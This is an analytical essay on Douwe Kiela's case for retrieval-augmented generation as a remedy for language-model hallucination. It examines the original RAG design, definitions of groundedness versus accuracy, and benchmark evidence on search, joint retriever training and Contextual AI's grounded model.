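# Douwe Kiela's case for retrieval as a remedy for hallucination and unreliable AI

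## Why does Kiela want language models to look things up?

Douwe Kiela is an AI researcher who co-wrote the 2020 paper that named retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In RAG, a system finds documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model, which writes its answer from them. According to a conference biography, AI Engineer's *Douwe Kiela*, he worked on RAG at Facebook AI Research, later headed research at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and in 2023 co-founded Contextual AI, which sells retrieval systems to businesses. In May 2026, Google DeepMind agreed to hire more than 20 of the company's researchers, including Kiela, and to license its technology for roughly $100 million, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg Law's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026).

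RAG addresses a problem caused by how language models store facts. Training adjusts a model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside the network, and spreads what the model learns about the world across them. Researchers call this parametric knowledge. A model that answers from its weights alone produces false statements in the same fluent, confident tone as true ones, and the reader has no source to check them against.

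### How retrieval-augmented generation works

Lewis, Perez and colleagues described the original design in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. A neural network called an encoder turned each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that roughly captures the chunk's meaning. Together, the vectors made up the index, the searchable store of documents.

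When a question comes in, another encoder turns it into a vector of the same kind. The retriever scores chunks by multiplying the two vectors together (a dot product), and keeps the few that score highest, five or ten during training. The generator, in this case a language model with 400 million parameters, then reads the question joined to a retrieved chunk and writes an answer. In symbols:

p(y|x) ≈ Σ_z p(z|x) · p(y|x,z)

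Here x is the question, y is a possible answer and z is one of the retrieved documents. The retriever gives each document a weight, p(z|x), for that question. The probability that the generator writes y when given both the question and that document is p(y|x,z). Multiplying the two for each retrieved document and adding up the products (Σ_z) gives p(y|x), the probability that the whole system gives answer y. This is an approximation because the sum includes only the top few documents.

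Suppose the retriever finds two documents and gives the right one a weight of 0.3 and a wrong one 0.7. The generator produces the correct answer with probability 0.9 from the right document and 0.1 from the wrong one. The system then gives the correct answer a probability of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34, so it fails about two times in three, even though the generator usually answers correctly when it has the right document. Swapping the two retrieval weights raises the probability to 0.66 without any change to the generator.

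The formula also uses parametric knowledge, since the generator's weights still shape every word. Lewis and colleagues saw this when they asked for a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway from a variant of the system that can draw on a different document for each token (a word or piece of a word). As the system began the title *The Sun Also Rises*, it relied mainly on the document that mentions the novel. After the title's first token, it weighted the documents evenly. The researchers suspected that the generator could finish the title unaided, and it did when they gave the same language model the opening words without any documents.

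Newer models can take in very long texts, but Kiela still favours search, mostly because of cost. In *RAG Inventor Talks Agents, Grounded AI, and Enterprise Impact*, a 2025 interview with the venture capital firm Madrona, he compared the long-text approach to rereading a whole Harry Potter book for every question about it. He made an exception for summarising a document, where he said one should give the model the entire text. He also thought the fixed sequence of 2020 was out of date, and preferred systems in which the model decides whether to search, where to search, and whether to try again after a poor result.

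### The argument from a separate index

Kiela set out the general case in Stanford CS25's *Retrieval Augmented Language Models*, a lecture to students in late 2023. He began with five faults that, by his account, kept businesses with strict accuracy requirements from relying on language models:

- Hallucination: models make things up, often with great confidence.
- Missing attribution: nobody can link a statement to the source that supports it.
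- Staleness: a model has nothing on events after its training data ends.
- No way to revise: a European company may have to delete personal information by law, and researchers do not really know how to take a fact out of a model's weights.
- Poor customisation: a general model is hard to fit to one organisation's own data.

Most of the list in Kiela's lecture had already appeared that June in *Announcing our $20m seed round*, the post that launched his company, Contextual AI. The post was a pitch for a product meant to fix these faults, though that is no reason to dismiss the list.

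Kiela explained the remedy by comparing two kinds of exam. Students taking a closed-book exam must memorize everything beforehand, while those taking an open-book exam only need to be able to find the right page and use it. A language model on its own is like a student taking the closed-book exam, and RAG lets it look things up as it could in an open-book one.

Kiela's argument is roughly that knowledge in a model's weights is hard to inspect or change, while knowledge in a separate index is ordinary text. An organisation can therefore customise the system by adding its own documents, keep it current by adding new ones, and revise it by correcting or removing old ones. The remaining two faults are addressed if the generator also states only what the retrieved text supports, because the model then makes less up and readers can trace a claim to its source document.

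The claim about changing the index is well supported, because Lewis and colleagues tested it. They listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked their system who held each one, first with a Wikipedia index from 2016 and then, without retraining, with one from 2018. The system named the correct office-holder 70% of the time for 2016 using the 2016 index, and 68% of the time for 2018 using the 2018 index. When the index and year did not match, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2018 index on 2016 office-holders and 4% for the 2016 index on 2018 office-holders. About three in ten answers were wrong even with the matching index, but replacing the index clearly changed the system's answers.

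Deleting information is harder than updating it. Removing a page from the index does not change the generator's weights, and the Hemingway test showed on a small scale that a generator can supply a fact with no document present. Removal from the index may well be enough for a company's private files, which the model never saw in training, but it probably is not enough for a person whose details were all over the public web.

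The weakest premise is that the generator will stick to its evidence, as Kiela acknowledged in the lecture. A model such as GPT-4 might disregard the retrieved text and continue to hallucinate, which was one of his reasons for training the retriever and generator together. In 2025 his company, Contextual AI, reported in *Introducing the most grounded language model in the world* that general-purpose models frequently hallucinate even when given the correct documents, because they favour what they learned in training. Contextual AI was selling the alternative, but its admission undercuts any claim that adding an index is enough. Attribution has the same weakness, because retrieving a page does not prove that the page supports the sentence.

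Kiela suggested that, at the extreme, one could build a generator that can handle English and reasoning but contains no facts, so that all its knowledge comes from the index, and that such a model could not hallucinate. That seems too strong, because a model with no facts of its own could still misread a passage or join two passages that do not belong together. Nobody had such a model, and Kiela told Madrona in 2025 that his group had worked on the idea after the original paper and that it "turned out to be quite difficult".

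### From pictures to Wikipedia

Kiela came to retrieval from an older question about how words get their meaning. At the time of his doctorate, language software commonly represented a word by the other words that tended to occur near it. In his Cambridge thesis, *Deep embodiment*, Kiela (2017) objected that this makes meaning circular, since each symbol gets its content only from other symbols. Models built this way often missed plain physical facts, such as that bananas are usually yellow. His remedy was to "ground" words in perception by combining text with images, sound and even smell.

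Kiela told Madrona that RAG began when he and Ethan Perez, then a doctoral student working with him, wondered whether they could ground language in other text instead of images. Wikipedia was the obvious candidate, and they would treat it as true, or "sort of true".

Kiela's meaning of "grounding" changed between his thesis and his later work. In the thesis, grounding ties a word to something outside language, as a photograph of a banana does for "banana". He later used the term for tying a sentence to other text, such as a Wikipedia article about bananas, which connects the sentence to the world only as well as the article's editors did. By the thesis's standard, that isn't grounding, because the source is also language. This may not matter much for answering questions if the text is reliable, but grounding in the later sense doesn't guarantee that an answer matches the facts. The 2020 paper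 warned that Wikipedia, or any other outside source, "will probably never be entirely factual".

### What Kiela means by hallucination

In common use, a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Towards the end of the Stanford CS25 lecture, Kiela complained that many people in the field confuse hallucination with making a mistake. For him, a model hallucinates only when its output departs from a text or other standard taken as true. He told Madrona that this happens when the output is "not grounded in the context that is given", after someone has told the model to treat that context as true.

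The corresponding virtue is groundedness, the degree to which the documents given to the model support its answer. This differs from factual accuracy, which is whether the answer is true, regardless of the documents.

Suppose a museum's chatbot answers questions from a visitor guide that gives the closing time as five o'clock. In spring the museum starts closing at six, but nobody updates the guide. If the chatbot answers "five", its answer is false but grounded in the guide, so it isn't a hallucination by Kiela's definition. If it answers "six" because its training data included a news item about the change, that answer is a hallucination even though it's true, because the guide doesn't support it.

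Real systems produce both grounded answers that are false and true answers that are not grounded. The test with political leaders put the same questions to the 2016 index whichever year's list was used to mark the answers, so a user in 2018 would have received the former office-holder's name about 70% of the time, in line with the index. Lewis and colleagues also found that, on one set of questions, their system answered correctly 11.8% of the time even when no retrieved document contained the answer. Some of those answers may have come from clues in the documents, and others presumably came from the weights. *A Glitch in the Matrix?* deliberately set grounding against truth with Fakepedia, a collection of false encyclopedia-style texts for which a perfectly grounded answer is untrue. The aim was to find out whether models follow what they read when it contradicts what they have stored.

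Kiela thinks other people use the word "hallucination" wrongly, and its history partly supports him. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to anything that the source document did not support, true or not. It spread to false statements in general only later. But Liu and colleagues do not conclude that the older sense is the correct one. They argue that every use of the word assumes some reference world that fixes what is true and some rule for settling conflicts between sources. In their example, a model has a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination, and someone who studies general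 question answering might not. On this view, Kiela has chosen the documents as his reference world, with the rule that they take precedence over other sources. That is reasonable for a company chatbot, but it does not show that people who choose the real world are confused. Kiela himself allowed in the lecture that for a model with no documents the standard is whatever we consider true.

Kiela's choice has practical advantages. A tester can check an answer against a page without researching the facts independently. The customer can decide what counts as true, for example by allowing only peer-reviewed papers in the index. Kiela also wanted a control for how strictly a model keeps to its sources, because a marketing department may want it to make some things up, but a bank will not.

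Defining hallucination as departure from the documents also makes strong claims easier to make. Under that definition, a model trained to stay with its documents will hallucinate less almost by definition, and a seller can report the improvement without showing that more of the answers are true. Readers easily mistake this improvement for greater accuracy. When Contextual AI released a model in 2025 that scored well on FACTS, which the company described as a groundedness benchmark, VentureBeat's *Contextual AI's new AI model crushes GPT-4o in accuracy* reported the result as a claim to the highest "factual accuracy" in the industry. Kiela was more careful about accuracy when Madrona asked, and called the hope of 100% a "pipe dream".

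Groundedness does not prove that the documents are true or that the retriever found the right ones. In the earlier example, the retriever puts a weight of 0.3 on the right document and 0.7 on the wrong one. A perfectly grounded generator would always give the correct answer from the right document and never from the wrong one. The probability of a correct answer would then fall from 0.34 to 0.30, because the generator would no longer occasionally override the wrong document. With the weights swapped, the same change would raise the probability from 0.66 to 0.70. In this example, following the documents more closely helps only if the retriever puts more than half its weight on the right one.

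## How much does retrieval reduce hallucination?

The evidence Kiela cites for retrieval is an experiment he helped run at Facebook AI Research. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) compared chat models of the time with and without access to Wikipedia. The share of one model's responses containing a hallucination fell from 68.2% without access to 7.9% in the best version with it. The drop is too large to dismiss, but the ratings measured something narrower than whether responses were true, and retrieving more documents undid part of the gain.

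### The 2021 dialogue experiment

Retrieval is harder in a conversation than for a quiz question, because the subject may have come up several turns earlier. Shuster and colleagues trained and tested models on two collections of conversations between crowdworkers. Wizard of Wikipedia has 22,311 conversations on 1,365 topics, and CMU_DoG has 4,112 about films. In both, one speaker could read Wikipedia text while chatting, and the models learned to write that speaker's next line. Some tests used "unseen" topics, which never came up in the training conversations.

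The baseline was BART-Large, the generator from the 2020 RAG paper. The retrieval versions differed mainly in how they combined the Wikipedia passages they found:

- RAG-Sequence drafts a whole response from each document separately, then weighs the drafts by the retriever's scores.
- RAG-Token, the variant that wrote the Hemingway clue, blends the documents at every token.
- FiD-RAG builds on a method called Fusion-in-Decoder. The generator first processes each document separately alongside the conversation, then draws on all of them at once as it writes. Plain Fusion-in-Decoder leaves its retriever untrained for the task, and FiD-RAG substitutes one that has already been through RAG training.

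Eight annotators, all researchers from the authors' lab, then judged 100 responses to Wizard of Wikipedia conversations on unseen topics, giving 180 annotations for each of nine systems. They marked whether a response contained some correct knowledge, whether any of it was factually incorrect or a mixture of different ideas, and whether it made them want to continue the conversation. A response could therefore count as both knowledgeable and hallucinated.

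| System | Documents | Hallucinated | Knowledgeable | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-Large | none | 68.2% | 34.1% | 85.5% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 9.6% | 94.9% | 71.2% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0% | 93.2% | 77.4% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5% | 88.7% | 81.9% |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 7.9% | 96.1% | 78.0% |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 19.8% | 81.4% | 81.4% |

The paper's summary gives the reduction as "over 60%", which matches the gap of 60.3 percentage points between BART-Large and FiD-RAG with five documents. This understates the result, since hallucinated responses fell by 88% relative to BART-Large. But the conversation also became duller, which Shuster and colleagues attribute to some models relying too much on the retrieved text.

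A sample of 100 responses is small but large enough to detect a gap this size. If the responses were independent, the margin of error would be about 11 points either way.

The comparison may have favoured retrieval. BART-Large was trained to imitate fact-filled replies that people had written with a Wikipedia page open, but it didn't have the page. That probably taught it to invent specifics, and a model trained to admit ignorance might have hallucinated much less even without retrieval. The annotators also saw the retrieved document beside each response, so they could probably tell which systems used retrieval, and their own lab had built those systems. I expect a stricter test would narrow the gap somewhat but not close it.

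### What the ratings measured

One of the paper's sample conversations is about the footballer Thierry Henry. BART-Large wrote that he was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams, both of which are false. FiD-RAG wrote that he was born in 1977 and was the current manager of the French club Monaco. Henry had left Monaco by the time the paper came out, but Shuster and colleagues did not mark the claim as false, because he still had the job when they collected their copy of Wikipedia.

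As with the museum chatbot's closing time, the answer is grounded but out of date. The annotators were asked about factual errors, but in practice the standard was an old copy of Wikipedia, which was also the retrieval systems' only source. So the 7.9% is closer to a measure of how often a system departed from Wikipedia than of how often it said something false. The two will be nearly the same for most topics, but where Wikipedia is wrong or out of date, the ratings favour the systems that copy it.

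The paper's automatic measure, Knowledge F1, gives even more weight to groundedness. It compares the words of a response with the Wikipedia text that the human speaker used for the same turn. If P is the share of the response's words that occur in that text, and R is the share of the text's words that occur in the response, the score is 2PR/(P+R), usually multiplied by 100. A ten-word response that shares four words with a 20-word passage has P = 0.4 and R = 0.2, and scores about 27. Ordinary F1 compares the response with the human's reply instead, so matching small talk also raises the score.

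FiD-RAG raised Knowledge F1 over BART-Large from 17.4 to 29.6 on seen topics (a 70% gain) and from 15.0 to 27.8 on unseen topics (an 85% gain). The researchers concluded that retrieval helps even more on unfamiliar subjects. In points, though, the two gains are almost equal (12.2 and 12.8), and the percentages differ mainly because BART-Large scored lower on unseen topics. Ordinary F1 on seen topics rose only from 20.9 to 21.1.

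A true statement scores badly on Knowledge F1 if it is about something the human didn't mention. The metric still tracked the annotators' judgements well across the nine systems, with a correlation of −0.95 with the hallucination rate, against −0.55 for ordinary F1. It is much less informative for the film conversations, where even the human replies scored only about 5.

### Why more documents made things worse

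Giving FiD-RAG 25 documents instead of five raised its hallucination rate from 7.9% to 19.8%. For RAG-Token, the rate rose from 17.0% to 21.5%, but chance could easily produce that difference in a sample this small. Chance is a less likely explanation for FiD-RAG's increase, partly because its Knowledge F1 also worsened as documents were added. On seen topics, that score fell from 27.7 with five documents to 21.2 with 25 and 15.9 with 100. BART-Large scored 17.7 on the same conversations without any documents.

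This is probably because documents further down the list are less relevant, and a generator that reads them all together mixes their facts. In 25.7% of cases in a test on unseen topics, the standard RAG retriever's first choice contained the sentence the human had used. Its first five choices contained it in 33.7% of cases, so the four extra documents added the right sentence in only 8%. RAG-Sequence, which never blends documents, scored 27.9 with five documents and 27.8 with 50. For designs that blend documents, the evidence supports Shuster and colleagues' warning that "throwing lots of documents into a model" can do subtle harm.

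This complicates Kiela's case because more evidence is not necessarily better. Newer models may handle distracting documents better. In a controlled test in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026), accuracy was 62.5% with five distracting documents, 57.8% with ten, 60.9% with 15 and 57.8% with 20. This is a much weaker trend than FiD-RAG's, and it may not be a trend at all.

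### The same model with and without search

Models have improved greatly since BART-Large, so the 2021 percentages can't be applied to current systems. Most newer comparisons test a single model with and without web search. Web search is a loose form of RAG that draws on the unvetted open web, so these comparisons may understate how much a carefully chosen set of documents can help. The gain from retrieval is still large for obscure or recent facts, but it has shrunk in percentage points for well-documented subjects because current models make few errors on them unaided.

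OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) has the clearest comparison across two generations of models. OpenAI tested the models on LongFact, which asks for detailed answers about concepts or about objects such as people and places, and FActScore, which asks for biographies. Another model, o3, listed the factual claims in each answer and checked them with a web browser. The table gives the share of claims with errors.

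| Test | o3, no browsing | o3, browsing | GPT-5-thinking, no browsing | GPT-5-thinking, browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact-Concepts | 5.9% | 4.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| LongFact-Objects | 7.9% | 5.1% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| FActScore | 24.2% | 5.7% | 3.7% | 1.0% |

On the biographies, browsing cut o3's error rate by 18.5 points and GPT-5-thinking's by only 2.7, because the newer model made fewer errors without browsing. Browsing eliminated about three-quarters of the errors in both models. On the two LongFact tests, it eliminated a slightly larger share of GPT-5-thinking's errors than of o3's.

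The choice of model can also matter more than browsing. The older GPT-4o had an error rate of 1.1% on LongFact-Objects offline, according to a *Nature* article excerpted in Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less Than Previous Models Do*. That is well below o3's 5.1% with web access.

Results differ for short questions about obscure facts. On SimpleQA, a set of such questions, OpenAI found that GPT-5-thinking answered 55% correctly and 40% wrongly without the web. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that it answered 95.1% correctly with web search. GPT-4o scored 44% without the web, and a search version of it scored 90%. The gain was 46 points for GPT-4o and 40 for the newer GPT-5-thinking, which could have gained little more because about 3% of the benchmark's own answers are probably wrong.

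Fan and colleagues built a harder test of 950 conversations, each with three questions, on law, medicine, research papers and programming. Outside programming, models had to cite a source for every factual claim. A claim counted as hallucinated if the source did not exist or did not support it. Search cut the average hallucination rate from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2-thinking, and from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5.

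The results behind those averages vary widely by model and subject. On medical guidelines, search cut Opus 4.5's hallucination rate from 85.6% to 29.2%. GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse with search on legal questions, as did Opus 4.5 on programming, though both changes are small enough to be chance. The test also puts models without search at a disadvantage, because they must cite sources from memory and can fail on a true statement if the reference is bad.

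For the research questions, Fan and colleagues measured bad references separately from claims that the cited source did not support. With search, GPT-5.2-thinking's rate of bad references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but its rate of unsupported claims fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Opus 4.5's rate of unsupported claims fell further, from 83.9% to 29.5%. Search evidently helps models cite real sources much more than it helps them cite sources that support their claims.

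A model can answer less accurately with a poor search tool than with none. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* reports that, on questions about fast-changing knowledge, GPT-5.4 scored 48.6% without search and 70.1% with OpenAI's own search tool, but only 36.1% with DDG and 41.0% with Tavily. The generator was the same each time, so the differences came from the retriever.

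It is less clear whether stronger models gain less from search in general. Some results suggest that they do:

- In *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026), search added 25.0 points on average for three small models looking up entries in a shipping code. For the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 it added 5.6 points, at 538 times the cost.
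- *AgentHop* (2026) tested 19 models on questions about scientific citations. Those that did worse from memory generally gained more from search and other tools.

But in *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), which had models check claims that can go out of date, all the models did about equally well from memory. Search added 27.0 points for the small qwen3-8b and 42.1 for the much larger gpt-oss-120b. The gain plausibly depends on how much a model gets wrong without search and how well it uses what it finds. As models improve, they make fewer errors without search but also use search results better, so the net effect varies from test to test.

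The trend is hard to trace in the newest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests hallucination only on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and does not report results with and without browsing separately.

The graders are also a problem, because OpenAI and Fan and colleagues both used models that search the web. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) found that web search consistently helps models detect hallucinations, but that the quality of the retrieved evidence limits how much. If a popular web page is wrong, the model that answers and the model that grades may both rely on it, and the error will count as correct, much as an answer giving Thierry Henry's old job did in 2021.

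In everyday use, the model often decides whether to search. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) took prompts for which models had chosen to search and ran them again with search disabled. Search generally improved the answers, although the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models and measures. Even with search, the answers were worse than those to prompts for which the models had not searched. Harder questions presumably explain some of that difference, but the researchers concluded that search does not yet make up for the gaps in models' knowledge.

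## Does training the retriever and the model together make answers more reliable?

Kiela proposes training the generator and retriever together to keep the generator from ignoring retrieved documents. Published experiments partly support this idea. Training a generator to use retrieved text greatly improves its answers, while also training the retriever adds a smaller and less consistent gain. Contextual AI built its business on doing both, but it published too little for outsiders to tell how much joint training contributed.

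### The complaint about frozen RAG

Kiela told students in the Stanford CS25 lecture that by late 2023, most people used the name RAG for a cruder system than the 2020 one. Developers took a ready-made encoder, often the one at the top of a public leaderboard, filled a database with its vectors, and pasted the search results into the prompt of a model such as GPT-4. Kiela calls this frozen RAG, because nobody trains either part to work with the other. He compared the retriever and generator to two halves of a brain that don't talk to each other, and his company nicknamed the result "Frankenstein's monster".

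The retriever finds passages that resemble the question, but these may not be the ones that help the generator answer it. The generator may have had little training in answering from search results, so it can rely on knowledge stored in its parameters instead. Contextual AI's 2024 announcement, *Introducing RAG 2.0*, argued that deep learning has repeatedly favoured systems trained end to end over systems that engineers assemble and tune by hand.

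Kiela told Madrona that anyone with access to a model's weights should, at least in theory, be able to get better results by training the model than by prompting alone. That is hard to dispute when both approaches use the same model. But the developers of the strongest models mostly keep the weights private, so a business often has to choose between a weaker model it can train and a stronger one it can't. RePlug, a method Kiela covered in the lecture, is a compromise that trains only the retriever, to favour documents that make the generator more likely to give the right answer.

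### How joint training assigns credit

The 2020 system was trained on questions and correct answers, with no labels for which documents to retrieve, so it had to learn which ones helped. In the earlier example, the right document had a weight of 0.3 and contributed 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 of the total probability of 0.34, so its share of the credit is 0.27/0.34 = 0.79.

Training raises the right document's score in proportion to the gap between that share and its current weight:

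0.79 − 0.30 = 0.49

It lowers the wrong document's score by the same amount, since 0.21 − 0.70 = −0.49. The retriever computes its weights by exponentiating the scores and rescaling the results to sum to one. If a single training step changed the two scores by these amounts, the right document's weight would rise from 0.30 to about 0.54, and the probability of a correct answer from 0.34 to about 0.53.

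The retriever learns nothing from a question that the generator can answer equally well without the right document. Suppose the generator gave the correct answer with probability 0.9 from either document. The right document's share of the credit would be 0.30, the same as its weight, so training wouldn't change its score. A generator that can answer more questions without the right document therefore provides less training signal for the retriever, at least on well-known facts.

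The same shares determine what the generator learns. In the original example, 79% of the weight goes to answering correctly from the right document. The other 21% goes to giving the same answer while reading the wrong document, which rewards the generator for overriding its evidence. This kind of training rewards correct answers, so it improves groundedness only where following the documents leads to them. A company that wants a generator to stick to its sources has to train for that separately.

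### What each part of the training adds

The document encoder takes the most computation to train because any change to it makes every stored vector out of date, so the system has to encode the whole index again. Kiela said in the lecture that, for a very large index, this is like re-encoding the internet after every training step. To avoid this, Lewis and colleagues trained only the question encoder and the generator in the original RAG, and left the document encoder frozen.

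*Atlas* (Izacard, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) estimates how much computation it takes to refresh an index of 37 million Wikipedia passages during training. Refreshing the index once every 1,000 training steps added about 30% to the computation. By the same formula, refreshing it after every step would take roughly 290 times as much computation as the rest of the training.

Kiela has cited the 2020 paper as evidence that frozen RAG performs badly. He told Madrona that its frozen baseline involved no training at all and "doesn't really work", or at least that training did much better. In the paper, however, Lewis and colleagues froze only the retriever and still trained the generator. Freezing the retriever lowered RAG-Sequence's score from 44.0 to 41.2 on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, and from 55.8 to 52.1 on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. RAG-Token's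 score on Natural Questions fell further, from 43.5 to 37.8.

Those are useful gains, but the system still works without them, scoring 41.2 instead of 44.0. On a fact-checking task, an old keyword-matching method called BM25 did slightly better than the trained retriever, by 75.1 to 74.5. The test may understate the value of training, though, because the frozen retriever had already learned from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The baseline's generator was also trained, so its score isn't evidence about a system that freezes both parts.

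*Atlas* comes closer to testing that. Izacard and colleagues trained a language model with three billion parameters on either 64 or 1,024 examples of each of three tasks: answering questions, checking facts and writing Wizard of Wikipedia dialogue. Some versions had first gone through a longer stage of general training (pre-training), in which they filled gaps in text using retrieved passages. The table gives average scores across the three tasks.

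| Pre-training | 64 examples | 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval at any stage | 26.5 | 34.2 |
| No joint pre-training; retrieval added for the tasks | 30.0 | 34.9 |
| With retrieval, retriever fixed | 42.2 | 51.1 |
| With retrieval, retriever also trained | 45.7 | 51.0 |

Adding a retriever to a model that had not been pre-trained with one achieved little. Pre-training the model with a fixed retriever raised the average by 12 to 16 points. Training the retriever as well during pre-training added another 3.5 points with 64 examples and nothing with 1,024. Izacard and colleagues concluded that the language model benefited most, by learning to use and combine what it retrieved. In the lecture, Kiela grouped the second and third rows as roughly frozen baselines that training easily beats, but only the second is far behind.

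Training the retriever mattered more in the final stage, when the system learned the tasks. With 1,024 examples, the average score was 48.3 with a fixed retriever, 51.0 when only the question encoder was trained, and 51.7 when the document encoder was trained too. With 64 examples, training the question encoder alone gave the best average (45.7, against 44.1 for both and 41.1 for neither). Kiela acknowledged that training only the question encoder, which takes less computation, is often good enough, but said it depends on starting with good document vectors. He expected broader tasks to require training the document encoder too.

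These models were small by current standards, and many newer ones are trained extensively to use search tools before customers use them. Frozen RAG built on one of these newer models is probably closer to the third row of the table than to the second.

### What Contextual AI showed for RAG 2.0

Contextual AI announced RAG 2.0 in 2024 as the full version of joint training. The company said it pre-trained, fine-tuned and aligned all the components as one system, sending corrections back through both the generator and the retriever. It called the results Contextual Language Models and compared them with frozen systems it had built from GPT-4 and open models such as Mixtral.

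The tests covered several abilities:

- Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA measured whether a system could find and state short answers. The company allowed only one search per question on HotpotQA.
- HaluEvalQA and TruthfulQA stood for faithfulness to the evidence.
- FreshQA tested fast-changing facts, with a web search index.
- FinanceBench, a set of finance questions, stood in for customers' confidential data.

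Contextual AI reported that its models beat the frozen systems by a large margin on all these benchmarks. It presented the scores as charts and does not seem to have published a technical paper with the models' size, training data or methods. No outside group appears to have replicated the results.

The company said it had put significant effort into the baselines, including adding worked examples to the prompts and dividing the documents carefully. But it still chose the systems its own product was compared with. The first three tests also count an answer as correct only if it matches the expected wording exactly, which favours a system that has learned to write terse answers over one that is only instructed to. The company did not say in its announcement whether it trained its models on the benchmarks' own practice questions, as Lewis and colleagues did in 2020. If it did, the advantage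 would be even larger.

The evidence on hallucination is more limited. GPT-4 has no score on HaluEvalQA or TruthfulQA because scoring requires internal probabilities that the company could not obtain for it. The comparison on faithfulness therefore covers only weaker models. TruthfulQA is also an odd measure of faithfulness, because it tests whether a model repeats common human falsehoods. A model can do well by knowing the truth, whether or not it follows any document.

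The announcement compares whole systems that differ in many ways, so joint training could account for most of the lead or very little of it. The missing experiment would compare the same generator with a frozen retriever and with a trained one.

### The Grounded Language Model

In March 2025, Contextual AI released the Grounded Language Model (GLM), a generator trained to stick to the documents it receives. Kiela told VentureBeat that if a document gives a formula but notes that it holds only in most cases, most models repeat just the formula, while the GLM also includes the limitation. The company reported that the GLM scored 88% on the FACTS benchmark, against 84.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 79.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 78.8% for GPT-4o.

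*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures groundedness with 1,719 prompts, each containing a request, a document of up to 32,000 tokens and an instruction to use only that document. Three language models judge each response, and a judge marks the whole response inaccurate if it contains a single unsupported claim. Responses that evade the request also fail. Because every prompt already includes its document, the benchmark doesn't test a retriever. The GLM's score is therefore evidence for training a generator to be grounded, but it doesn't show whether the retriever should be trained alongside it.

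The comparison was also slightly uneven because Contextual AI claimed its result for the public half of the test, while the figures for Claude and GPT-4o match averages over the public and private halves. Jacovi and colleagues' published results work out to 81.9% for Claude and 78.2% for GPT-4o on the public half alone. The GLM still leads both, but its lead over Claude shrinks from 8.6 points to 6.1.

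The judges' inaccuracy is a bigger problem. When Jacovi and colleagues checked them against human ratings, the three judges passed 32% to 56% of the responses that people had marked as ungrounded and failed 5% to 17% of those that people had approved. With errors that large, a lead of three or four points, like the GLM's over Gemini, doesn't mean much.

The specialist's lead was also brief, with a general-purpose model drawing level within about three months. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists a June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8%, apparently on the same version of the test. Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), also described its general models as state of the art on FACTS.

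Later scores look lower because Google changed the judges. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the same prompts but used newer judge models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 74.2%. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.2%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Cheng and colleagues did not test the GLM, so these figures don't show how it would compare.

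The new scores give Kiela some support on one point. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0% for grounding, below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it was far better at answering from memory (76.4% against 63.2%). GPT-5.1 scored 50.0% for grounding, well below GPT-5's 69.6%. General progress does not automatically make a model more grounded, so a developer who wants groundedness probably still has to train for it.

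### Would a model without knowledge stop hallucinating?

The GLM is far from Kiela's idea of a generator that contains no facts and so supposedly could not hallucinate. According to a Google Cloud case study, Contextual AI considered building a model from scratch but instead adapted Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The GLM therefore started with everything Llama had learned, and its training only discourages it from using that knowledge.

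Some evidence suggests that much of a model's knowledge can move into an index. With 64 training examples, the largest version of *Atlas*, with 11 billion parameters, scored 42.4% on Natural Questions, almost three points better than PaLM, a Google model about 50 times its size that answered without retrieval. DeepMind reported a similar reduction in model size for a system called RETRO, but Kiela said in the Stanford CS25 lecture that he had tried several times to reproduce the result and failed.

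Moving knowledge out of the model would still not eliminate hallucination. FiD-RAG hallucinated more with 25 documents than with five, even though its stored knowledge was the same, so the extra errors must have come from how it read and combined the documents.

Kiela did not explain to Madrona why building such a model had proved so difficult, but one likely reason is that reading requires knowledge of the world, which is hard to separate from knowledge of the language. Suppose the museum's guide lists it as closed on public holidays, and a visitor asks about 26 December. To apply the rule, a model needs information about whether that date is a public holiday in the museum's country. A model with no facts would have to look this up, along with many other things that the guide's author took for granted.

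### Why not put everything in the prompt?

Kiela argues that even models that accept very long inputs benefit from a retriever, trained or not. His main argument, the Harry Potter comparison, is about efficiency. If a retriever narrows a collection of two million tokens down to 2,000, the generator reads a thousandth as much text for each question. Kiela also argued in the lecture that designers make long inputs practical by having the model attend to only part of the text, which amounts to retrieval inside the model.

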